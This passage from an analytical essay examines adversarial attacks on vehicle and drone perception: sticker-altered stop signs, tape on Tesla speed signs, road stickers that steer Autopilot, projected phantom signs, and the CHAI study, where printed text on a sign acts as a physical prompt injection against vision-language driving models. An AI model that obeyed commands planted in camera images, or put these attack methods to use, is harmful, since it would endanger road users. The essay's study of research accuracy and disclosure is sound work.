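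The team tested far more cautiously than Miller and Valasek had with the Jeep. They drove in a mostly empty car park with no other vehicles moving. They altered only signs they owned, and a team member held the sign in place so that it never stood beside a road.

### From a classifier to "self-driving cars"

The researchers wrote in an FAQ published with the paper that the attack would "most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". Morris (2017) quoted that sentence in the Fortune article *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*. He added that the researchers had trained their own AI on a library of sign images rather than using a commercial vision system, and that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. These caveats took only one short paragraph, but he put it last, after opening the article by calling the work a "troubling preview" of how people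 could trick self-driving cars.

Other reports did not distinguish between fooling a classifier and fooling a car. According to Autoblog (2017), the researchers had "figured out how to hack self-driving cars". The article described the posters and stickers in some detail and explained that an attacker would have to know the car's algorithm or approximate it. It also quoted an engineer at Voyage, a self-driving start-up, who pointed out that a car could use its location to reject a motorway speed limit in a town. But it never mentioned that the researchers had not tested a car, so the engineer's comments sound like a defence of vehicles that had already failed.

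The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Hack a Self-Driving Car by Putting Stickers on Street Signs* reprinted Autoblog's text under a headline that implied a particular car had been hacked. Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) had a subheading about how little it takes to "send autonomous cars crashing into each other". SC Magazine reported that the researchers "fooled the vehicles" two-thirds of the time, and Global News attributed the mistake to "the car's camera". In *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*, The Drive reported that the team had examined the programs cars use to identify objects. The experiment involved no such programs, and the only vehicle in it was used to carry the phone.

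Specialists made the same mistake. In *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier wrote that the researchers could confuse the sign-detection algorithms of self-driving cars. A reader, Sean Colbath, called the title completely misleading and proposed a less exciting but correct one, "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built".

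The researchers are partly responsible. The abstract that Schneier reproduced in August 2017 claimed high success rates "for real road sign recognition". The team meant that the signs were real, but a hurried reporter could easily think the recognition system was real too. The sentence that would have prevented this mistake was in the FAQ, on a separate web page. A clause in the abstract saying that nobody had tested a commercial car would have reached many more of the people who wrote about the work.

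Universities connected to the authors also described the work inconsistently. UC San Diego, where one of the authors had earned his doctorate, announced that the team had "demonstrated how self-driving cars can be tricked into making dangerous mistakes". The university acknowledged only in the last paragraph that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which included two of the authors, was clearer. It attributed the misreadings to "the researchers' road sign classifier" and presented the work as a way to improve future vehicles, but readers still had to infer that no commercial car was involved.

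### A dispute about detectors

Researchers were meanwhile arguing about whether the attack would work on anything resembling a car's vision system. Shortly before the stop-sign paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois had published a much more comforting result in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They used three existing methods to alter pictures of stop signs, printed the pictures and photographed them from two distances. They then ran YOLO, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in a scene, on the photographs.

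From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the strongest of the three attacks. From a metre and a half, the effect nearly vanished, with detection rates of 28% and 27%. The printed signs were small, so these distances correspond to several metres for a full-size sign. The group then put a camera on the windscreen of a Lincoln and drove towards larger printed signs, which YOLO rarely misidentified. On one approach, it mistook an altered stop sign for a sports ball in two frames but identified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and the car can rely on what most of the frames show.

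The paper's evidence was much weaker than its title. The researchers tested three attack methods, none designed to work across changing distances, and admitted that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant parts of its output. At a metre and a half, YOLO also missed most signs, altered or not, which is itself worrying. The text concluded more cautiously that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. The title alone would have misled a driver about the risk, much as Autoblog misled its readers, but by understating it.

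The stop-sign team had designed its patterns to work at different distances and angles, so its results answered part of this argument. Lu and his colleagues replied in October with a direct test, reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). Their crucial point was the difference between a classifier and a detector. A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture that someone has already cropped to it. A detector receives the whole street scene and has to find the sign as well. The box it draws around the sign is usually slightly off, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled before the detector names the sign, and the surroundings provide further clues. The stop-sign team had cropped every frame closely before classifying it, which removed much of the variation that might have stopped the patterns from working.

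Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers thought the effect so obvious that they did no statistical tests. Their result is good evidence that the 2017 stickers would not have fooled a car that used one of these detectors. It does not show that detectors are safe, because the stickers had been made for different models. The researchers explicitly declined to claim that detectors are safe and wrote only that no one had yet produced a pattern that worked on one.

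The "currently" in their title proved justified, because by the end of December the stop-sign team had new stickers that fooled YOLO. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the details. The team now tried to make the detector miss the stop sign altogether, rather than mistake it for a speed limit sign. Because a sign moves around in the camera's view, their software placed and rotated it at random while searching for a pattern. They had full access to YOLO, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

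| Alteration | YOLO, indoors | YOLO, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The first two columns show that detectors are not immune. The last column supports Lu's caution about applying one system's results to another, since outdoors the stickers failed on Faster R-CNN in about four frames out of five. The paper's abstract gives the Faster R-CNN figures for the poster but omits the weaker ones for the stickers. All the rates also count as successes any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign.

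Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on a complete system was "an important open question". A car's detector is one part of a longer chain of software, which would normally act on most of the frames rather than a few. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) had been bolder a few months earlier, writing in a December blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, that if a real autonomous vehicle met such a sign, "it would not see the STOP, possibly leading to a crash". They had not tested a real autonomous vehicle, and their earlier FAQ had advised readers against drawing this conclusion about existing ones. The researchers themselves were responsible for this overstatement, though reporters may have been responsible for the August headlines.

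Years later, researchers had still tested such attacks mostly on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues, who tested commercial systems, wrote that this left the risk to commercial cars "largely unclear".

### The knocked-over sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, questioned whether anyone would want to attack a stop sign with a carefully computed pattern, as both sides of this dispute assumed. They were mainly criticising papers on defences. By their count, more than fifty of these papers studied an attacker who receives a picture at random and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work under a rule like that and could not find one.

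Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone making a security claim should state a realistic threat model and consider whether an easier method would achieve the same thing. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, can crop the video or film it off a television, since viewers will put up with the result. A spammer can create an image from scratch.

They applied this to the stop sign with a photograph of one lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it defeats every classifier from any angle and in any light. Self-driving cars also have to cope with signs blown down by the wind and pedestrians with road signs on their T-shirts. A car that can safely handle a missing sign should also be able to handle a misread one. A reader commenting on Schneier's post had already quoted a 1997 Washington Post report about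 three friends who stole road signs to decorate their home. A lorry later killed three teenagers whose car drove through a junction where the stop sign was missing.

This is a strong argument against treating the stickers as a major new danger to the public, but it does not make them harmless. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer and that the attacker can more easily deny it. A passing driver may report a fallen sign within the hour, whereas a stop sign with a few rectangles on it could stay up for months. A stop sign that a car reads as a 45 mph limit might also be worse than no sign at all.

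In a car with driver assistance, stickers on a stop sign are less dangerous than a missing sign, because a driver who is paying attention can still read the sign with stickers on it. This doesn't apply to a car with no human driver, since nobody is there to read the sign.

Even a short warning about the 2017 work could have drawn on all of this. The researchers had shown that someone with a colour printer can deliberately cause a particular kind of model to make mistakes, but not that any car makes those mistakes or that vandals would try to cause them. Engineers choosing a vision system for a future car had good reason to read the paper, but drivers had no reason to do anything differently.

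### Signs that give orders

Unlike the stickers, which exploited patterns that mean nothing to a person, the signs in the second study contain ordinary words. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, describes attacks on robots and vehicles that use a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input and answers in text. Engineers hope that such models will help vehicles handle situations too rare for training data to cover. DriveLM, a research system for driving, prompts the model with a series of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, before choosing an action.

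The weakness arises because the model converts the operator's written instructions and the camera's picture into the same internal form and works out its answer from both. Words on a sign in the picture can therefore influence the answer much as the operator's words do. This is a physical form of prompt injection, which also affects chatbots. The paper's illustration, a cartoon and not an experiment, shows a police drone giving up its search for a getaway car when someone holds up a sign with different instructions.

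Holding up a sign often fails. In one test, DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, faced a crossing with pedestrians on it and correctly decided to stop, although a sign in view read "Proceed". When the researchers kept the word but changed the sign's colours, the system decided to go. Their method therefore searches for the wording and appearance that work best across many pictures of a scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see.

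In simulation, the attack's best success rates were 95.5% on CloudTrack (which helps a drone follow an object from the air), 81.8% on DriveLM and 72.8% on a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. On a physical robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%. "Real-world" in the paper refers to this vehicle, which was not a commercially available car. All four figures are maximums, so they show what the attack can achieve under favourable conditions, not how often a typical sign would work. The researchers also report that signs made for one setting also worked in others more than 70% of the time on average, and that the attack worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

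Burbano and colleagues use a more realistic threat model than many in this field. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see inside the model, and can only put a sign where the camera will pick it up. But the attacker must be able to test signs on the model beforehand and must know the operator's standing instructions to it. The researchers argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documents, which is plausible for a popular product but harder to judge for vehicles not yet on sale.

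Compared with knocking over a stop sign, the printed commands also add more danger than the stickers did. A printed command might make a car drive at pedestrians it has already noticed, which neither removing a stop sign nor any equally simple vandalism would do. This would require a vehicle that lets a vision-language model decide whether to stop and has no separate system to brake for people in the road. The researchers say the attack is impossible against simpler vision systems that only recognise objects. A careful headline would therefore name the kind of vehicle as well as the kind of attack.

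OpenAI makes GPT-4o, so there was arguably a vendor, and a researcher could have sent it a report. But OpenAI could at most have made the model less likely to obey signs. Whoever builds a vehicle decides whether a model's written answer should control it, and researchers had built the systems in this study. A published paper might reach the people who may one day make the same design choice in a commercial car, but a private report to OpenAI would not have.

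Burbano and colleagues also released their code, data and attack materials so that others could reproduce the work. This resembles full disclosure, and Scott Culp's objection to published exploits applies in principle. The immediate harm is probably low, because attackers have few vehicles of this kind to target. That could change if carmakers adopt such models, since the code will still be available.

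### The same outlet, nine years later

In 2017 The Drive told its readers that researchers had fooled self-driving cars. Its article about the printed commands, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, was more careful. The headline still uses the word "hijacked", but for "self-driving AI" rather than a car. In the opening paragraph, The Drive explains that the work involves AI models that help to control vehicles and is "not necessarily a danger that faces existing autonomous vehicles (yet)". Readers learn the main limitation almost at once, whereas Fortune's readers in 2017 had to reach the end of the article.

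The caveat "not necessarily a danger" is still too vague, because it leaves open whether somebody had tried the attack on a commercial car and failed, or nobody had tried it. Only a failed attempt would give owners some reassurance.

A university can take the same care in its own announcement. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes work by Sara Rampazzi's group on heat-sensing cameras. The headline names the component and the cause of the trouble, a heat source. The summary beneath it reports three vulnerabilities that "could cause" drones or autonomous vehicles to miss real obstacles or detect ones that are not there. It adds that the team has developed defences and that nobody has to hack the device. This use of "hack" is more accurate than Autoblog's.

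Even so, the summary moves from a camera to a vehicle in one sentence, without specifying whether a complete drone or car ever missed an obstacle in the tests. It also leaves out whether the fault lay in one maker's camera or in thermal cameras generally. That omission matters for disclosure as well as accuracy. Unlike a home-made classifier, the cameras have a vendor, and an owner would want to know whether that company has heard about the problem.

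### Where exaggeration starts

The best evidence on who is to blame for headlines like those of 2017 comes from health news, and it suggests that much of the exaggeration does not start with reporters, whom researchers often blame. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories, to find out where the exaggeration began.

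*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) summarises an earlier finding that many of the exaggerations in health news were already in the university press releases, which scientists approve. The exaggerated releases did not receive more coverage than the others. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015, and describes the original link between exaggeration in releases and in news as strong.

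These studies counted three kinds of exaggeration in press releases: giving firmer advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying results from animals or cells to people. The third closely resembles what happened with the stop sign. Researchers tested the stickers on a home-made classifier instead of a car, roughly as they might test a drug on mice instead of patients, and in both cases the exaggeration consists of not mentioning the substitute.

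The comparison is limited because the health studies are observational, so they cannot prove that a release caused the exaggeration in a story. A surprising result might tempt the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. The studies also cover British universities and biomedical research, where specialist correspondents handle many of the stories and most papers have passed peer review. The stop-sign paper had not passed peer review, and motoring and gadget sites wrote much of the coverage.

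The order of events in 2017 does not fit the health pattern neatly either. The FAQ was more cautious than the headlines, and the authors' boldest statement about a real vehicle came in December, four months after Autoblog's article, so it cannot have caused the August coverage. The ambiguous phrase in the abstract may have contributed, but reporters who had the FAQ, as Morris did, could have checked the phrase against it.

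Researchers may still worry that a caveat will reduce their publicity. Fortune and The Drive covered the two studies despite the caveats, although it is impossible to tell from two published articles how many editors lost interest. The finding that exaggeration brought health press releases no extra coverage is more useful here. If it holds for security research, a team gains little by writing "self-driving cars" when it means "a classifier that we trained", and it risks misleading drivers.

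University press offices also seem able to write more accurately about research. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that releases overstated causes less often after the 2014 study than before it, though the timing alone does not prove that the study was responsible. Press offices could make the equivalent correction for a stop-sign study by adding one sentence about which system the researchers had tested.

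## Tesla's lane keeping and speed-sign reading: the Tencent and McAfee reports

The stop-sign team fooled classifiers that it had trained itself, so it had no vendor to notify. Two corporate laboratories then tried similar attacks on Teslas that people already drove. In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported that a few small stickers on the road could lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of tape could make an older Tesla read a 35 mph speed limit as 85. Both laboratories notified Tesla. It had already patched the one conventional software flaw among the findings, but it announced no repair for the errors its cars made in recognizing lanes and speed signs.

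### One patch and two dismissals

Tencent's Keen Security Lab broke into Teslas remotely in 2016 and again in 2017. Nie, Liu and colleagues explain in *Over-the-Air* that the lab at first showed only a video of the 2017 attack and withheld the technical details for a year. The lab's 2019 report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, describes tests on a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 driver-assistance system.

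In one attack, Keen's researchers gained root access to the computer that runs Autopilot, which gave them complete control of it, and then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. This worked without restriction when the car was parked or using cruise control at high speed, but only at about 8 km/h just after a driver had shifted from reverse to drive. The flaw was an ordinary software vulnerability that Tesla had fixed in release 2018.24, so Keen could publish its break-in program in an appendix without endangering cars that had the update.

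The other two findings concerned perception, and neither required breaking into the victim's car. Tesla's automatic wipers start when a neural network judges from a camera's view of the windscreen that rain is likely. Keen displayed a pattern it had computed on a television in front of the car, and the wipers started even though the windscreen was dry.

The researchers first tried to hide a lane marking from the car. They managed it only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and they credited Tesla's lane recognition with "good robustness". Creating a false line was easier. They put small stickers on the ground at a junction and switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane marking and drove into the oncoming lane. The report describes one such scene and gives no success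 rate, so it shows that the mistake is possible but not how often it would happen at other junctions.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's post announcing the report included Tesla's reply to each finding. Tesla said it had fixed the main steering vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, both before Keen reported this research. It said drivers would never encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, the automatic wiper feature was still in beta, and owners could operate the wipers by hand. Tesla said the lane finding was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to.

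Tesla's answer about the wipers is fair, since wiping dry glass is mostly a nuisance. Its answer about the lanes is weaker, because a car on the wrong side of the road can kill people. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, defended Tesla in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. He called the stickers "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug, and thought it would be extremely difficult to set a proper limit for such interference. He has a point, since nobody blames a tyre maker when someone scatters nails. But nails would stop any car, whereas a human driver would ignore a few small stickers. Keen suggested that the car should have disregarded any lane leading into oncoming traffic. Engineers could work on that design weakness regardless of who put the stickers there.

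Owners can check whether their car's software includes Tesla's patch for the steering flaw, but Tesla dismissed the sticker attacks, so there is no fixed version to look for. Researchers also have less reason to report flaws that a vendor dismisses. Tesla's bug bounty paid up to $15,000 at the time, but the company told FreightWaves that Keen's report did not qualify, although it praised the effort. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. Tesla objected that someone had "artificially altered" the surroundings, which is true of every attack that uses stickers or altered signs.

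Readers also needed to know which finding the patch covered. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* opened by describing a vulnerability in Tesla's firmware that let outsiders remotely steer the car into the opposite lane. This combined the patched vulnerability with the road stickers into an attack that Keen had not reported. A reader could think that strangers could still steer the car remotely, or that Tesla's update had fixed the car's response to the stickers. MIT Technology Review kept the findings separate, though it described the car as "careening into the oncoming traffic lane", which is more dramatic than anything in Keen's account.

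### From four stickers to a strip of tape

McAfee's researchers, led by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, started by repeating the academic work. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how they trained a classifier, connected it to a webcam and designed stickers that made it read a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. Information Age had covered this lab work in 2019. According to McAfee, cars at the time did not use stop signs to control the brakes, so the team switched to speed limit signs, which some cars did use.

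Colleagues lent the team two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera from Mobileye, a supplier owned by Intel, with a chip called EyeQ3. The researchers could not inspect its software, so this was a transfer attack. They tested it on a real product, which the 2017 team had not done. The stickers worked almost immediately, so the researchers used fewer and fewer to find out when the attack would fail. They went from four stickers to one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, and the car's display still showed 85.

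By this stage, little of the computed pattern was left. Lengthening one stroke of a 3 so that it looks more like an 8 takes no knowledge of machine learning. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* suggested that rust, wear or stray debris might have the same effect. McAfee did not report testing this, but if so, the camera could make this mistake without any attacker, and owners would have more reason to know about it.

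The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that McAfee tested various stickers on the Model X 125 times over four days. McAfee used the strip of tape in 43 of those tests, and the camera read 85 in 25 of the 43, or 58%.

A wrong speed limit on the display could make the car go faster only if the car also had Speed Assist, which determines the limit, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed. After the camera had misread the sign, the driver had to double-tap a lever to switch on cruise control. The system then took 85 as its target every time. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, added that the researchers could produce the effect only by following a particular sequence of steps.

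The car never reached 85 mph in the demonstration because the driver braked at about 50. The tape would not have made it run into a queue of traffic either. According to *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, Stumpf's (2020) article for The Drive, the cruise control responded mainly to the vehicle in front.

### Five months' notice

McAfee had a policy of giving vendors 90 days before publishing. It told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020, which gave Tesla 145 days and Mobileye 139. Both companies expressed interest and thanked the researchers, but neither had a plan to address the problem on the existing platform. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Povolny told the magazine that owners could not upgrade to the newer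 hardware.

Because no patch was coming, the cars remained just as easy to fool throughout the wait, and further delay would not have helped their owners. McAfee also could not have followed Scott Culp's advice to describe the effect but withhold the method, because anyone who sees a photograph of the sign knows both. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether drivers and carmakers could use the information. Carmakers plainly could, because other companies were still designing systems that read signs.

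During the notice period, Mobileye told McAfee that more recent versions of its camera handled these cases. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest version, which the tape did not appear to fool, but it described this testing as "very limited". That limit matters because the tape had also failed to fool the old camera in 18 of 43 attempts. At that rate, three attempts in a row would all fail about 7% of the time. McAfee's post does not give the number of attempts on the new camera, so readers cannot judge how reassuring the result is.

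Mobileye also disputed that McAfee had found a flaw. It did not regard tricking the camera as an attack, and a spokesperson said in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* that a human could also misread the altered sign as 85. Jalopnik's writer replied that no sober person would. Neither side offered a test with drivers, but McAfee said that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Those people presumably read it as 35, which counts against Mobileye's claim. Mobileye's stronger point was that it had designed the camera to support a human driver, so a misread sign in these cars did not show what a driverless car would do, particularly one that could check the limit against a map.

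### "Highly academic" findings and their headlines

McAfee closed its post with a "reality check". The researchers wrote that an attacker could feasibly cause harm this way, but that the work was "highly academic at this time". Povolny went further in Beene's story, calling it "quite improbable" that anyone would see the attack in the wild before fully autonomous vehicles arrived. He told MIT Technology Review that the team was not trying to spread fear or sensationalise.

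Few headlines reflected this. The Register described the Tesla as "massively breaking the speed limit". Fox Business ran the headline *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers*, and MIT Technology Review likewise reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour". That figure is the difference between the true limit and the false one. The driver braked at roughly 50 mph, and the car was already moving when the test began, so it had gained less than 50 mph. The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020) was more accurate because it included the word "Some".

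The articles varied more than the headlines. Beene's story joked about the score, but it reported in the third paragraph that McAfee did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists, and later explained the particular sequence and the age of the cameras. Fox Business quoted the "highly academic" caveat but followed it with a lawsuit and a petition about Teslas accelerating unexpectedly, which McAfee's work did not connect to the tape. CBS News included a much stronger conclusion than the researchers drew, quoting Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, who said the study demonstrated "how dangerous the feature can be for everyone on the road".

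CBS News and MIT Technology Review also repeated the 2017 mistake of saying that stickers had fooled a self-driving car in the stop-sign study. Beene correctly wrote that the stickers had fooled a computer vision system.

McAfee contributed to the most exaggerated article, TechRadar's *Smart cars could be hijacked via AI hacking*. On the same day as its careful post about the Teslas, McAfee published *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020), a general introduction to attacks on machine learning. It warned that attackers could "wreak havoc in security operations with disastrous effects" and described McAfee as its industry's leader in the field, but also noted that nobody had documented such an attack outside research. TechRadar quoted the sentence about havoc and told readers that the technique could "completely override the software systems" of cars on sale. It then wrongly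 explained the attack as poisoning the data used to train a model. The tape changes what the camera sees and leaves the model unchanged. A reporter who had worked only from the post about the Teslas would have found it much harder to make these mistakes.

### How many cars?

McAfee mentioned near the start of its post that more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras. That figure covered all versions of the cameras, but The Register attributed it to the EyeQ3 system alone. To get a more useful number, Stumpf used Tesla's sales from September 2014 to October 2016, when the company fitted the EyeQ3 to Autopilot cars. He estimated that about 50,000 vehicles were vulnerable to this exact trick, perhaps fewer if owners had scrapped some.

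Other carmakers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, had used the same chip. Stumpf put the total at up to 5.7 million vehicles. He started with the 8.7 million chips shipped by the time the EyeQ3's successor appeared in 2018 and subtracted the 3 million vehicles that Mobileye had supplied before the EyeQ3. The total shipped seems unlikely to have grown from 8.7 million in 2018 to more than 40 million by early 2020, so his figure may be too low. He knew of no such test on any of those other vehicles, so he had no data showing that they were vulnerable. Some may only display the limit without passing it to the cruise control, in which case the tape would make the car display the wrong limit but would not change its speed.

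So a reporter could have chosen 50,000, 5.7 million or 40 million. Only the smallest figure covers cars in which anyone had shown the complete effect, from the tape to the acceleration. The other two cover related equipment, and reporters need to tell readers what each figure covers.

### Would the driver notice?

Tesla's answer to Keen, that the driver can always override the car, applies to the tape as well. This works only if the driver notices the problem in time to correct it.

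The argument is quite strong against the tape. A driver would probably notice the car surging towards 85 in a 35 mph zone and brake, as McAfee's researchers told The Register. The argument is weaker against stickers at a junction, where the car may meet oncoming traffic very soon after it leaves its lane, and another group later designed a road patch to act faster than a driver can react. The argument also relies on drivers doing what they should, and some do not. CyberScoop reported Tesla's statement alongside the arrest of a Tesla driver who had allegedly fallen asleep drunk at the wheel, and a fatal crash that US investigators blamed partly on insufficient controls in the car's system.

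Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 American car owners for *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, which they presented in 2023. The participants looked at pictures of a normal stop sign and an altered one, and of a clean road and one with a patch of artificial dirt designed to mislead a lane-keeping system. They could tell the altered pictures from the normal ones, but on average they still leaned slightly towards thinking that a car's AI would recognise the altered sign and the lane lines.

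Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, about 11 seconds long. In one, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who watched this drive, 54 said that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned a problem with the sign itself. When asked what information a driver would need to take over safely, 25 gave answers suggesting that they had not understood why anyone should take over. The other 43 participants watched the car swerve off the dirty patch into a truck. Most of them recognised that the AI had made an error, but several attributed the swerve to ice.

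Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers have limited awareness of these attacks. This weakens Tesla's argument less than it seems to, because a driver can correct the car without recognising an attack. Someone who thinks the car has hit ice will still grab the wheel. The answers about the stop sign are more troubling, because many viewers apparently saw nothing to correct. A driver who would react at once to a violent error may therefore miss a small one that looks like ordinary driving.

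The survey cannot settle the question for Teslas. Participants sat at a computer, where they could not feel the car accelerate or brake. The researchers designed the study around level 3 cars, which prompt the driver to take over, and included no speed limit sign. They also acknowledged that the sign's size and the viewing angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to spot. A driving simulator study, with people who believed they were just driving home, would be a better test.

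Even where the argument holds, it shows only that the harm is likely to be small, not that the car read the road correctly. A vendor could use the same argument to dismiss any perception error in a level 2 car, including one that would be easy to correct.

In Beene's story, Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, disagreed with Tesla. She considered such attacks dangerous because the attacker needs access only to the outside world, not the car. This does make them easy to carry out, but Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that knocking over a stop sign is just as easy.

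### A warning without a repair

Owners of the affected Teslas learned of a fault that nobody was going to fix. Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) noted that Tesla's control over the software had also kept the researchers from finding a specific fix. McAfee wrote its post for the industry and gave owners no instructions, although Povolny had told MIT Technology Review that he also wanted to raise awareness among consumers.

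Yet these owners could protect themselves more easily than the Jeep owners could before Sprint blocked the port. They didn't have to stop driving or sell their cars, because checking the displayed limit before double-tapping the lever would have caught the error the tape caused. A useful warning would have named the affected cars, Teslas with Autopilot built between September 2014 and October 2016, and explained that the camera could mistake an altered 35 for an 85 and that no update was coming. It would also have told drivers to compare the displayed number with the sign before using cruise control, and to brake if the car accelerated unexpectedly.

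Owners could do less about Keen's finding. They could steer by hand through junctions with odd markings. Beyond that, they could do little except follow Tesla's standing advice to watch the road, though the report gave them a concrete reason to do so.

In February 2020, McAfee offered the reassurance that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs, but this was soon out of date. At the end of August, Electrek's *Tesla releases new software update to visually detect speed limit signs* (2020) reported that update 2020.36 used the cars' cameras to read speed limit signs. Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* lists the feature for cars with the newer Hardware 3 computer. Malay Mail (2020) reported that drivers could also set cruise control to the current limit by pressing the sign on the screen.

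McAfee's statement that new Teslas were safe from the tape trick included the word "currently" and was accurate when written. Tesla's newer system used different cameras and software, which McAfee could not have tested before the system existed. Tape would not necessarily fool that system, but an owner who remembered only that new Teslas were safe was now relying on a statement about cars that worked differently. A date and a software version would have made it easier for owners to see when the statement had stopped applying to their cars.

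## Projected images and emergency lights: when the maker says there is no flaw

In 2019, McAfee's researchers and a group including Ben Nassi, then a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, each told Mobileye that one of its cameras misread signs. Mobileye told both groups that this was not a flaw. Nassi's group had used projected images to fool a Mobileye device and a Tesla, both products on sale, and Tesla dismissed the findings too. In 2024, Nassi and other researchers reported that the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle can make detection software miss the vehicle. That study did not test any car's driving system, but several news outlets linked it to a series of Tesla crashes.

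### A speed limit on a wall

The group began with the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that drivers can add to a car. It warns about speed limits, lane departures and likely collisions, but it cannot steer or brake, which makes it level 0. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a screen showing projected speed signs. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried, including a triangle and a star. A sign had to appear for only 100 milliseconds. The trick worked at every hour of the day, though best in the evening and at night.

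They then flew a drone with a projector and displayed a 90 km/h sign beside a street with a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye reported the limit to the driver as 90 km/h.

The researchers also projected 21 speed limits they considered unrealistic, such as 3, 43 and 200. The device ignored 15 of them and rounded most of the others to a familiar number, showing 69 as 60, for example. Nassi and colleagues concluded that the system does not ignore such signs, although it had ignored most of them.

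They also wrote that an attacker with a projector was "effectively remote controlling a targeted car", but the device they tested only informs the driver and cannot control the car. Ars Technica noticed this at the time, in an article reposted as Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, and joked that it limited the video's "wow factor". By 2021 the group had corrected the claim. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote that the attack caused the system "to issue false warnings", which is what the tests had shown.

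### A pedestrian made of light

A Tesla Model X can act on what it detects, so the tests on it had more serious results. On a closed road, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian in front of the car while it drove at 18 mph on cruise control. The car's display showed a person, and the car slowed to 14 mph. In another test, they projected false lane lines, and Autopilot followed them towards the oncoming lane until the driver took over. A person held the projector because local rules banned drones near the road.

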